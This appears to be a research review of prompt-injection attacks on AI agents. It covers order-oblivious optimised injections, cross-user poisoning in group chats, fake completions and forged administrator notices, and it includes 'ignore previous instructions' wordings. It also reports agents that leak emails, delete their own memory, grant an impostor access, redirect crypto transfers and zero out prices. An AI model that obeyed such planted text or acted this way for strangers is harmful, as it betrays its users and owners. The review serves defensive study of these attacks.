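The attacker has a pool $\mathcal{X}_s$ of invented reviews. He draws a random handful, $\mathcal{X}'$, adds his own segment, shuffles everything (Per stands for permutation) and measures the loss. $L(x)$ is the average loss over all such draws, $f$ is the model and $s_s$ is an invented version of the retailer's instruction.

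A small example with made-up numbers shows why averaging the loss over positions helps. Suppose there are three reviews, so Ben's can come first, in the middle or last. One text has a loss of 0.1 in last place and 6 in the other two. It nearly always works in last place and almost never elsewhere, so its overall success rate is about 30 percent. Another text has a loss of 1 in every place, which gives a success rate of 37 percent. An attacker who assumes he will come last prefers the first text. The order-oblivious loss, averaged over the three places, is 4.0 for the first text and 1 for the second, so minimising it selects the text with the higher overall success rate.

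The invented reviews, which Wang and colleagues call *shadow segments*, stand in for the ones the attacker can't see. GPT-4o wrote them from public details such as the product's name, category and price, with instructions to vary the length, tone and rating. They don't have to match the real ones closely. For the review task, the researchers optimised the attack with ten segments at a time, then tested it among 100 real reviews that differed clearly from the invented ones in length and content.

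The attacker's segment contains a plain statement of what he wants, with optimised text on both sides. The text before the statement is meant to make the model disregard earlier reviews, and the text after it is meant to do the same for later ones. This addresses the weakness of attacks written to go at the end of the input.

### How orderGCG searches for the text

Nobody can calculate the order-oblivious loss exactly for a long list, since even ten segments have more than 3.6 million orders. The attacker has to estimate it from a few randomly sampled orders, which is a problem for the standard search method, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG). GCG starts from an arbitrary row of tokens and shortlists replacements using the model's gradients, which predict how changing a token would affect the loss. It then tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats. A candidate can look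 best in one round only because it suits the orders sampled in that round.

Wang and colleagues' version, *orderGCG*, keeps a short list of candidates and remembers how each has done so far. Every round uses newly drawn shadow segments and orders. The algorithm measures each listed candidate again and updates its running average,

$$\bar{\ell} \leftarrow \frac{d\,\bar{\ell} + \ell_{\text{new}}}{d+1}$$

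where $d$ is the number of earlier measurements. It then produces variations of every candidate, and a variation replaces the worst entry on the list if its loss is lower. A lucky newcomer can still get in after one good measurement, but later rounds will probably push its average up and remove it. After 200 rounds, the attacker tries the remaining candidates on fresh shadow segments and takes the one that succeeds most often, because the candidate with the lowest estimated loss is not always the most successful.

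### Results with one contaminated segment

The experiments cover twelve models: seven open-weight models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training against prompt injection. The data come from Amazon Reviews (100 reviews per product), Multi-News (6 articles about the same event) and HotpotQA (10 Wikipedia passages per question), with 100 tasks from each. An attack counts as successful if the output contains a keyword from the response the attacker wants, such as "useless". The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over 50 random orders of the segments and, by default, over ten tasks that share one attack text.

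This table gives the average ASR in percent for the seven open-weight models:

| Attack | 100 reviews | 6 news articles | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Attack | 5.9 | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| Neural Exec | 7.1 | 36.5 | 20.5 |
| JudgeDeceiver | 56.8 | 40.1 | 48.5 |
| *ObliInjection* with ordinary GCG | 28.0 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| *ObliInjection* with one fixed order | 90.8 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| *ObliInjection* | 99.0 | 98.7 | 99.6 |

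Neural Exec and JudgeDeceiver are earlier attacks that also optimise their text with GCG. Neural Exec optimises for one order of the segments, while JudgeDeceiver tries its text in different places but never reorders the other segments. With one contaminated review in 100 on Llama-4-17B, Neural Exec succeeded in 7.0 percent of cases, JudgeDeceiver in 0.2 percent and *ObliInjection* in 99.8 percent. JudgeDeceiver's result was unusually low; it reached 99.2 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B in the same task. *ObliInjection* was far more consistent, scoring at least 98 percent in every combination of open-weight model and dataset except Mistral-7B on news articles, where it reached 93.8 percent.

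Results from two partial versions of the attack cast doubt on the claim that unknown order is the main obstacle. When Wang and colleagues used the improved search but optimised for one fixed order, the attack success rate still averaged 85 to 91 percent. It fell to between 28 and 62 percent when they used random orders with ordinary GCG. Most of the gain therefore came from the better search. Averaging over orders mainly removed the bad cases, such as Qwen-2.5-7B on news articles, where the fixed-order version reached only 40.4 percent.

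An attacker doesn't need a new text for each product. Wang and colleagues optimised texts on ten tasks from each dataset, and these texts worked on the other 90 tasks with average success rates of 96 to 98 percent. Optimising one text took less than four hours on a single graphics processor for most of the models.

The other segments in these inputs were ordinary text, so the rates do not predict which instruction the agent would follow if Carla's review also contained an optimised one.

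### Transfer to closed models

The attacker can't calculate gradients for a model whose parameters are secret, but he can optimise the text on several open-weight models at once and hope that it also works on the closed one. Against GPT-4o, texts optimised on one to four open models succeeded in at most 3 percent of cases, and a text optimised on five succeeded in 24.0 percent.

The rate rose to 95.2 percent when the attacker could also use *log probabilities*, which some services return to show the probability the model assigned to each token. With these, the attacker could calculate the loss on GPT-4o itself while still using open models to suggest replacements. The search took 120,000 queries, which a provider might notice. The resulting text also succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87.3 percent of cases, although nobody had optimised it for that model. Both closed models are much older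 than the leading ones of late 2026, so success rates against current models could be quite different.

### Why shuffling gives little protection

A retailer might shuffle the reviews before each summary so that no reviewer can count on a good position. Wang and colleagues did not test shuffling as a separate defence, but they averaged their attack success rate over random orders, so the 99.0 percent for reviews is already the rate when the retailer shuffles. Shuffling hides the order from the attacker, but *ObliInjection* works without knowing it.

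Shuffling lowers a simpler attack's success rate from its rate in the best position to its average over all positions. If the 51.2 percent that Guo and colleagues measured at the end of a document also applied to the end of a shared input, and the other two figures to the start and middle, shuffling would lower an attacker's rate from 51.2 to about 44 percent. The drop is much larger for an attack that works only in last place, which would succeed on average once in every 100 summaries of 100 reviews. But a retailer that makes a new summary every day would still have a 63 percent chance of publishing at least one manipulated summary within 100 days.

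Leaving out segments at random does no better. Wang and colleagues removed one random review, generated a summary, repeated this 50 times and took the majority result. *ObliInjection* still succeeded in 99.3 percent of cases, because each run had only a 1 percent chance of removing the attacker's review from the 100. They also tested detectors that check each segment separately, which missed most of the contaminated ones.

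### How much the wording matters

The best-known comparison of wordings, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *AgentDojo*. Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same malicious tasks in four wordings and counted how often it carried out the attacker's goal. Presenting the task as a to-do item worked in 3.7 percent of cases, an order to ignore previous instructions in 5.4 percent, and a more emphatic version of that order, taken from an earlier benchmark, in 5.7 percent.

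The fourth wording was made to look like a personal note from the user. It addressed the model by name and asked it to do the attacker's task first and the original task afterwards. The comparison table gives its success rate as 57.7 percent, but the paper elsewhere gives 47.7 percent for the same wording and model. The higher figure is probably a misprint, because choosing the best of the four wordings for each task produced only 57.6 percent. On either figure, the note worked at least eight times as often as any other wording. Using the wrong name for the user or the model roughly halved its success rate.

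These wordings no longer work well. In 2026, Guo and colleagues tried three templates of the same kinds on GPT-5.4, and none of them succeeded once. Text from an attacker model that they had trained against GPT-4o succeeded in 33.3 percent of 30 cases. The templates failed even in the places that the attacker model had chosen, so the difference on GPT-5.4 came from their wording rather than their position.

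Some current models still respond to simple requests. Li and colleagues found that asking Gemini 3 Flash for a positive review with a score of 10 out of 10 raised every low-scoring paper to at least 8. Asking it not to highlight any negatives raised only 31.6 percent of them that high. A plain request for a positive review did so for 77.2 percent, but adding an order to ignore all previous instructions before the request lowered this to 67.1 percent.

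### Repeating an instruction

If an attack works by increasing its segment's share of the attention weight, repeating the segment should help, but each copy adds less than the one before. If one copy has a 30 percent share and each further copy has the same weight before normalization, two copies have 46 percent and three have 56 percent.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tried to make a group of agents running on Llama 3 8B reveal a secret key. One prompt failed in all five trials. When they repeated it up to 15 times, the agents revealed the key in three trials out of five. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

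Even if the difference is real, repeated attempts alone could explain all of it, without the copies reinforcing one another. If each attempt independently has a 6 percent chance of success, fifteen attempts will produce at least one success about 60 percent of the time, while five single attempts will all fail about 73 percent of the time.

A larger test found no benefit from repetition. Li and colleagues put one, three, five, seven or nine copies of an instruction into the papers they gave to Gemini 3 Flash. With one copy, 50.6 percent of low-scoring papers had their scores rise to 8 or more, compared with 43.0 to 45.6 percent with three or more copies. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 79 papers, so the small decline may be chance, but a sample that size would have revealed a large gain.

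Repetition may help more when agents compete to be chosen. Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model a list of agents and asked them to pick one to book flights. Two of the agents were identical except that one's description appeared three times. The models chose the agent with the repeated description in 89.6 percent of cases on average and never chose the otherwise identical one. The remaining choices went to a general coordinating agent. Length, repetition or the order of the list could explain this, and a company that writes its own tool description can control at least the first two.

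### Depth in a chain of tool calls

An agent that works step by step may finish its task before it reaches the attacker's text. Rashidi (2026) measured this in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* by putting an instruction into the result of one of the first five tool calls. GPT-4o-mini attempted 20 tasks for each of the five positions. An attack counted as successful if the agent used a tool to act on a target the attacker had named, for example by sending an email to the attacker's address.

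| Depth | Runs that reached the text | Runs that followed it | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

The ASR at depth $d$ is the product of two probabilities:

$$\text{ASR}(d) = P(\text{reached} \mid d) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{reached}, d)$$

At depth 1 this is 0.90 × 0.67, and at depth 2 it is 0.35 × 0.57. Most of the drop comes from the first factor, because the agent often had its answer after one call. Every task needed at most three tools, so the zeros at depths 4 and 5 are weak evidence about longer jobs. When the agent reached depth 3, it also followed the text less often, in two of seven runs, but seven runs are too few to establish a trend.

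Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the instruction at any depth. At depth 1, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so the attack never reached it. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and did not comply. An agent that had to use its tools in every run could not avoid the attack by not calling them.

Guo and colleagues removed the effect of early finishing by counting only the runs in which the agent had read the attack. In the office tasks, they tested all 24 orders in which the agent could read its sources, and the ASR hardly changed with depth. This suggests that an early place helps mainly because the agent is more likely to get there. If an agent looking for Carla's repair shop stops at the first suitable listing, an instruction in the fourth has no effect.

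Other results suggest that timing itself sometimes matters. In *ToolHazard* (2026), attacks succeeded more often when the agent met them at an earlier step, although within a single tool result they worked better in later fields. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable when the malicious text appeared in a later screenshot, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more vulnerable when the text appeared in the first.

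## How one user's message becomes a rule for everyone in a shared conversation

Earlier messages stay in a group chat, whereas a program can discard a batch prompt or a set of reviews once the model has answered. Suppose Ben tells the agent in a retailer's support channel to recommend his repair shop whenever anyone mentions a broken phone. His message can still be there a day later when Carla asks about her cracked screen, and the agent may treat it as a standing rule and recommend his shop to her.

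### What the agent reads and what each user sees

Patlan and colleagues built MURMUR to measure how often this kind of cross-user poisoning works. They write the transcript after $t$ turns as

$$H_t = (m_1, \dots, m_t), \qquad m_\tau = (r_\tau, u_\tau, x_\tau, W_\tau)$$

Each entry $m_\tau$ has a role $r_\tau$ (user or assistant), a speaker $u_\tau$, the text $x_\tau$ and a tool trace $W_\tau$, which lists every tool call the agent made in that turn and its result. A user's message has an empty trace. At each turn the agent reads all of $H_t$, makes its tool calls one by one, and then replies to the person who spoke last.

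In MURMUR, each user sees only the messages of people working on the same task and the agent's replies to them, and only the agent sees the tool traces. Carla would see neither Ben's rule nor the tool call that booked her a repair at his shop. Patlan and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people in a busy channel ignore messages that don't concern them. In a real channel, Carla could scroll back and find Ben's message, so the assumption probably helps the attacker a little.

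The transcript records who said what, but Ben and Carla have the same role. Patlan and colleagues think this is why a model has trouble keeping one user's instructions from affecting another user's task.

### From a suggestion to an action

The attack has three steps. In the paper's illustration, a user first asks the agent to include a certain link in all reminders, supposedly so that people can find more information. The agent agrees, and the exchange stays in the conversation history while other people talk about other things. Finally, someone else asks about a reminder, and the agent's reply includes the attacker's link. The first message looks like something a colleague might reasonably ask for, unlike an order hidden in a document.

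An attack counts as successful only if it reaches the last step. The attacker has a target sequence of actions, $S_{\text{mal}}$, and succeeds if

$$\exists\, u \in U_{\text{benign}},\; \exists\, t' > t_0 : \quad S_{\text{mal}} \preceq \Pi_A(W_{t'}) \;\text{ and the step at } t' \text{ serves } u$$

Here $t_0$ is the time of the attack, $\Pi_A$ reduces a tool trace to its list of actions, and $\preceq$ means that the list matches the target. It isn't enough for the agent to promise to follow the rule, or to follow it while serving Ben.

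The messages in the experiments were less innocent than the one about reminders. Patlan and colleagues used a template in which a single user message imitates several transcript entries: a notice from a system administrator, the agent's agreement to it, and a record that the agent has saved the rule in its long-term memory. The message also tells the agent not to mention the rule unless asked. In their example, the attacker then asks a question that gets the agent to restate the rule, which adds a genuine confirmation from the agent to the transcript. MURMUR's success rates therefore apply to forged administrator orders, and a polite suggestion could have a higher or lower success rate.

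### How MURMUR turns single-user tasks into a group chat

MURMUR has 111 tasks, adapted from two existing tests of agents that serve one user at a time. Fifty are airline tasks from Tau-Bench, for which Patlan and colleagues split the information between two people. In one task, a customer asks how many suitcases she can bring, but only her travel companion knows the booking number. The other 61 tasks come from AgentDojo, 40 about office work and 21 about the chat service Slack. These still have one user each, but the user talks to the agent over several turns instead of giving it one instruction.

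A session runs up to five tasks at once. The attacker writes first. The program then repeatedly picks a random user whose task is unfinished, and GPT-4.1-mini writes that user's next message from a description of the user's personality and task. There are 14 attacks: three for the airline, six for office work and five for Slack. Pairing each attack with every task in the same environment gives 495 combinations.

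The framework has four measures:

- *Task success rate* is the share of users' tasks that the agent solves. A task counts as solved if the database ends up in the same state as it would have after the correct actions.
- *Step efficiency* is the average number of tool calls per solved task.
- *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's sequence while serving an innocent user.
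- *Attack persistence rate* is the share of successfully attacked sessions in which the attack affects at least $i$ tasks:

$$\text{APR}_i = \frac{|S_{\ge i}|}{|S_{\ge 1}|}$$

where $S_{\ge i}$ is the set of sessions with at least $i$ compromised tasks.

### Attack success, persistence and ordinary performance

This table gives the ASR in percent with one attack and one innocent task, and the task success rate in percent with three tasks and no attacker:

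| Model | ASR, airline | ASR, office | ASR, Slack | Task success, airline | Task success, office | Task success, Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 95.2 | 34.4 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.3 | 45.0 | 81.9 | 46.2 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.7 | 37.5 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 50.2 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 47.3 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 45.7 | 52.4 |

Averaged over the three environments, the attack success rate was 84.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 69.4 for GPT-4.1, 51.0 for GPT-4.1-mini and 18.8 for GPT-4.1-nano. A filter that screened users' messages for injected instructions lowered these rates to 56.3, 43.3, 30.7 and 6.8 percent. Attacks succeeded least often against the smallest model, but it was also the worst at its users' tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it wasn't capable enough to carry them out.

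To measure persistence, Patlan and colleagues ran one attack alongside five innocent tasks, in 103 sessions per model. Adding up their counts for the three environments gives:

| Model | Sessions with at least 1 task affected | At least 4 tasks | All 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 103 | 87 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72 | 44 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35 | 8 | 7 |

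Patlan and colleagues report that most successful attacks affected four or more of the five tasks. Across all sessions, 57 percent did, but Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for more than half of those cases. Among the three OpenAI models, 41 percent did.

Compromised tasks tended to occur in the same sessions. In the office environment, the attack on GPT-4.1 compromised 40 percent of tasks. If each task had been compromised independently, about 92 percent of sessions would have had at least one compromised task, but only 63 percent did. Perhaps the model tends either to adopt a rule for the whole session or to ignore it throughout. Some of the six attacks may also have been more effective than others, which would produce the same pattern.

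In successfully attacked sessions, the number of compromised tasks rises with the total number of tasks, from one in single-task sessions to an average of 3.3 to 3.5 in five-task sessions. The paper presents this as another sign that more activity amplifies the attack, but a rise is almost inevitable because a session with one task can't have more than one compromised task.

Patlan and colleagues suggest that models lose track of which task is which as a conversation fills up. In their test of GPT-4.1 without an attacker, the average task success rate was 67 percent with one task, 72 with two and 62 with five. The number of tool calls per task fell from 6.8 with one task to 5.6 with four, because the agent could reuse what it had already looked up, and then rose to 6.1 with five. This is some evidence of confusion, but confusion can't be the main reason the attack works, since it already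 succeeded against GPT-4.1 69.4 percent of the time with a single innocent task. A simpler explanation is that the attacker claims the message applies to everybody and nothing in the conversation contradicts that claim.

These sessions had one attacker, and the other users were simulations that never saw the rule and had no instructions to resist it, so none of them could contradict it. The experiments therefore can't show what the agent would have done if Carla had told it to ignore other people's rules when answering her.

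### Why the same order works better in a chat than in a document

Patlan and colleagues compared cross-user poisoning with ordinary prompt injection, using the same malicious goals. GPT-4.1 carried out the goals in 0 percent of office cases and 1.9 percent of Slack cases when they appeared in tool results, but in 45 and 82 percent when they appeared in another user's messages. Claude Sonnet 4's rates rose from 0 and 1.0 percent to 77 and 98 percent. The researchers conclude that training against prompt injection doesn't carry over to instructions from other users. However, the two attacks were also worded differently, and only the chat messages contained the forged notice and memory entry, so the forgery could explain some of the difference.

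A later experiment suggests that the channel matters a great deal on its own. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to its owner's messages, files and accounts. In group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a stranger directly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as sending cryptocurrency or turning off a firewall. The agent did what the stranger asked in all 15 cases (five goals on three platforms) with each of five models from 2026, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Emails that pursued the same goals with ten more elaborate disguises succeeded in only 2 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the model.

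Zhao and colleagues traced this to the way OpenClaw builds the model's input. It gives group members' messages the same "user" role as the owner's, while tool results get a separate role. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 2 percent of the malicious emails and none of the malicious documents, so it had evidently learned to resist instructions from those sources. That didn't help when OpenClaw presented a stranger's words as the user's. The stranger got an immediate response in these tests, so the tests show that a chat message has authority but not that its effect lasts.

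*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks that leave something in an agent's session history, long-term memory or saved skills, where an unrelated request later sets it off. Leading agents remained vulnerable to these attacks even when they resisted ones that had to work within a single request, and attacks through saved skills worked best overall. In MURMUR, the attacks clearly spread through the shared history, because those on GPT-4.1 stopped working altogether when the agent could read only messages from the user's own task group.

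### Two commercial agents

Patlan and colleagues also tried the attack on two agents in public use in 2025, on a Discord server where they controlled all the accounts. One of the agents, Continua, is a group chat assistant that had safeguards to stop one user's instructions from spreading to others, but the researchers got past them. One account then asked Continua to add a link to reminders, and it put the link into a reminder it created for another account.

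ElizaOS is a framework for agents that can transfer cryptocurrency. After an attacker planted a rule on Discord, an ElizaOS agent sent a later transfer to the attacker's address instead of the one in the request. The rule also redirected a transfer requested on X, because ElizaOS keeps a single memory for all its platforms. The paper says the agent transferred actual cryptocurrency, but the completed transfers it documents were on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value.

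ElizaOS initially blocked many simple attacks, and the record of them in the history made it more likely to refuse the next one. A shared history can therefore also spread caution. The attack succeeded once the researchers planted entries that neither ElizaOS nor the model could tell apart from genuine messages. Neither test produced a success rate, but both show that the attack can work outside a simulation.

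### Why ranking sources does not settle a conflict between equals

OpenAI trains its models to follow an order of priority, known as an instruction hierarchy. It resolves conflicts between Carla and a web page, but not between Carla and Ben, because both are users.

A model therefore needs a further rule for instructions of equal rank. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a chain of command for reconciling instructions. According to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version puts explicit instructions above implicit ones at the same level, and then later instructions above earlier ones. Giving priority to later instructions makes sense when one person changes her mind, but in a group it would favour whoever spoke last. The preference for explicit instructions would also favour Ben, who has spelled out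 what he wants in everybody's answers, over Carla, who only assumes that hers will contain no advertising.

Often there is no conflict for the model to notice. Ben has asked the agent to recommend his shop, and Carla asks where she can get her screen fixed. The agent can satisfy both of them, but Ben had no right to decide anything about Carla's answer. An order of priority doesn't specify whose answers each user may influence.

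When users really do disagree, someone has to decide how much each of them counts. Yang and colleagues describe an agent with $N$ users as choosing the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a)$$

within the limits of a policy about who may do and see what. $U_i$ is the value of the action to user $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that the organisation gives that user. Suppose Ana wants the channel's announcements in Spanish and Carla wants them in English, and each values her own choice at 1 and the other's at 0. If Ana outranks Carla, her weight is higher and Spanish wins. With equal weights, both choices score the same, and the formula can't choose between them. The agent could post in both languages or ask the group, but it needs a policy that tells it to.

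Only one of the tests by Yang and colleagues gives users equal weight. In it, an agent has to find a meeting time that suits everybody. The users' needs differ, but a compromise is possible. GLM-5.3, the best of 26 models, succeeded in 80.1 percent of cases. Llama 3 70B sometimes reported that everyone agreed even though one participant had said the time was impossible. In another test, some users try to trick the agent into revealing protected information, for example by falsely claiming to be authorised. None of the tests covers equal users who want incompatible things.

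Agents can apply one user's wishes to another even when the preferences are clearly labeled and there is no attacker. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could consult several users' preferences, such as for a hot drink or business-class flights. The prompt said whose preferences they were, and that the current user's were authoritative while the others' were only weak hints. Agents still made mistakes, such as using another user's naming convention in code when it broke the current user's own rule.

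*Harness-MU* (2026) proposes giving each user a fixed profile that defines their authority regardless of what anyone says in the conversation. That would make it harder for Ben to pose as an administrator. The retailer would still have to decide what one customer may ask for on behalf of the rest.

### What happened when strangers gave the orders

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents on Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw with either Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, had their own email accounts, and could run commands on their own machines. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge, but other people on the server could also talk to it.

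The agents did most of what non-owners asked unless it looked obviously harmful. They listed files, moved them and ran commands for people who had no connection to the owner. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said time was short and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent a file with details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later sent the full text of nine of them.

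Persistent demands, like urgent ones, could get an agent to comply. Ash, an AI agent, had named a researcher in a public post without asking. The researcher complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered, until Ash agreed to leave the server and refused to respond to other people. When its owner then said it could stay, Ash immediately agreed. Ash gave its owner's word more weight than the researcher's, but only once the owner had spoken up.

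That priority is only useful if the agent can recognise its owner. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's in a channel where Ash already knew them, Ash checked the underlying user ID and refused to cooperate. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and configuration and gave the impostor administrative access. In another test, a researcher posing as the owner got Ash to send a defamatory warning about a supposed enemy to its entire mailing list.

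In the case closest to cross-user poisoning, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" of rules for managing the Discord channel and to save a link to it in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the document online, so he could change the rules later without sending Ash another instruction. He added a list of banned members and special days on which Ash had to behave in a certain way. Ash removed people from the server, tried to get other agents to shut down, and shared the link with another agent unprompted. It refused about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded the rules after each refusal until it complied.

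Unlike in MURMUR, this attacker could revise the rule after seeing how the agent reacted, and other people's agents could pick up the rule. His victims also had little chance to object, because they didn't know the document had changed.

Several other attempts failed. An agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake configuration commands and authority tags, replying that such tags don't confer authority. Two agents refused to believe an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They were right, but their method was poor because they asked the owner's Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, and an impostor in control of the account would also have said yes.

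Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how common they are, and they didn't record every failed attempt. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program is meant for a single trusted group, and if several people can message an agent with tools, each can steer everything it has permission to do. A retailer that opened such an agent to all its customers would give Ben as much control over the agent as the retailer's own staff have.

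### The newsroom vending machine

A milder version of the same problem occurred at the *Wall Street Journal*, which let an agent called Claudius, based on Anthropic's Claude, run a vending machine in its newsroom in mid-November 2025. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, with instructions to make a profit. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine, described the trial in an account that To Vima reprinted.

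Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but it became easier to persuade after nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them convinced it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. Another told it that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and had to stop charging. In response to his message, Claudius cut every price to zero for the whole newsroom.

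Anthropic then installed a newer model and added a second agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. This worked until the journalist from the Soviet episode presented a forged company charter and board minutes, according to which the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed this claim on to the chief executive, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

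The journalists wanted free snacks and weren't competing with one another, so the trial doesn't show how an agent chooses between rivals. Their requests harmed the business that Claudius was supposed to run. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. A full context window might explain why Claudius lost track of its goal of making money, but it doesn't explain why it accepted forged documents as real when it had just received them.

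## False status messages that make a rival request look finished or cancelled

Ben could stop the assistant from answering Ana and Carla at all, instead of changing the answers they get. He might write that the assistant has already dealt with both requests, which would misreport the facts as the journalist's forged board minutes did. A *false status message* like this is text that one party writes to look like a report from the system, such as a notice that a task has finished, failed or been cancelled.

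In most experiments on false status messages, a single attacker tries to displace the task that the model is doing for its user, and no other customer is involved. The evidence that Ben could make the model drop Carla's request is therefore indirect.

### How a message can pass for a record

The retailer's program has a record showing that it received three requests and answered none. Unless the program copies that record into the input, the model has to infer from the text what has already happened. Its training data contained conversations in which answers followed questions, logs that ended with a line reporting success, and tool calls followed by their results. The model learned what these look like and what usually comes next. For example, a new question often follows a question and its answer. Ben can type text that looks like any of these patterns.

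To test how much such appearances matter, Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and wrapped it in 212 templates. Some templates explicitly attributed the command to the user, while others imitated the chat markers of other models. The researchers used their classifier to estimate how far the model treated the command as the user's words. In 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest estimates and 70 percent of the time in the group with the highest. The estimates also predicted success among templates that attributed the command to the same source.

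Posing as the system may be harder. Ye and colleagues found that a model treats text less like system text the further it is from the start of the input, and that inserting system markers later in the input made no difference. If a forged system notice in Ben's request works, the reason may be its content rather than the model mistaking it for part of the system message.

The PIAtlas scheme in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies attacks by how their text is built. Most false status messages are "structural spoofing", in which text imitates a trusted part of the conversation, such as a role marker, an earlier turn or a tool result. Claiming authority in ordinary prose is "social engineering", and claiming that the model's mode or environment has changed is "scenario framing". Attackers often combine techniques. Of 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, 1,633 paired structural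 spoofing with a manipulation of the instruction itself, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

### Fake completions

In a fake completion, the attacker writes what looks like the end of the assigned task, such as an answer or a line reporting success, and then states a new task. If it works, the model treats the earlier task as done and moves on. In the retailer's batch, this mainly threatens Ana's request, which comes before Ben's, since Carla's comes after Ben's and still looks new. The program can detect the false report by checking which replies it has sent. If Ana has received no answer, her request is still open.

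Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, a paper about a detector for prompt injection, attacked six open-weight models with a random mix of six types of attack. These include fake completions, forged notices from a system or administrator, and plain orders with no disguise. Every attack tells the model to output a certain phrase and nothing else, and it succeeds if the model does so instead of its task. This table gives the number of successes out of 500 attacks on Qwen3-32B. Each column keeps the precautions of the one before it:

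| Task | Plain prompt | Separate roles, tags and output label | Task restated after the data | Explicit warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | 458 | 379 | 25 | 1 |
| Translating | 443 | 294 | 187 | 190 |
| Summarising | 499 | 367 | 134 | 31 |
| Answering questions about a text | 262 | 143 | 50 | 18 |

Qin and colleagues do not report success by type of attack, but the types cannot have differed much when nearly all attacks worked or nearly all failed. With the plain prompt, 499 of the 500 attacks on summarising worked, so fake completions and forged notices must have worked almost every time. Undisguised orders must have too, so the disguise added almost nothing there. With every precaution in place, only one attack of any type worked on the sentiment task. Between these extremes, some types may have been much more effective than others.

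When the task was restated after the data, successful attacks fell from 379 to 25 for sentiment. A reminder there contradicts any claim that the task is finished, although it probably also helps against orders that make no such claim. Translation remained the most vulnerable task. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model asked to transform a text faithfully is more likely to pass on or obey instructions inside it.

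*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of a fake completion. It tested Qwen3-4B with malicious instructions, either alone or as part of the Combined Attack, which adds a fake completion and an order to ignore previous instructions. An attack succeeded if a second model judged that Qwen3-4B had carried out the attacker's instruction. The average attack success rate was 56 percent for the instructions alone and 72 percent for the Combined Attack, which had the higher rate on all 13 datasets. The gap was widest on a passage-retrieval task, where the rates were 17 and 59 percent. Because the Combined Attack adds two things at once, we don't know how much the fake completion contributes on its own.

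### Forged notices from the system or an administrator

A forged notice can also make a request look cancelled before the model reaches it. Ben might write, in the style of the retailer's support software, that customer 3 has withdrawn her question. When Carla's question appears a few lines later, the model has to decide whether to believe the notice or treat her question as still open.

The program can settle this because it has a record of which notices it has issued and whether Carla's account has cancelled anything. Damianakis and Psounis recommend separating sources more clearly, such as with delimiters and markings, to counter imitated structure. They recommend verification outside the prompt for authority claimed in prose, since formatting cannot establish whether a claim is true.

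Some of the forged notices in *BASIS* state that an administrator has revoked the previous task. Ben would write something similar, but here the revoked task is the model's only one, and the attacker supplies a replacement.

Geng and colleagues also built an attack that can use forged notices. A helper model rewrites the malicious instruction in ten styles, including an author's note and a system update. If none works, the helper model revises the text, making it subtler if a defence caught it and more commanding if the target model ignored it. This attack succeeded against undefended Qwen3-4B in 99 percent of cases on average. Because the attacker could try many times and in many styles, the result doesn't show how well a forged notice works alone.

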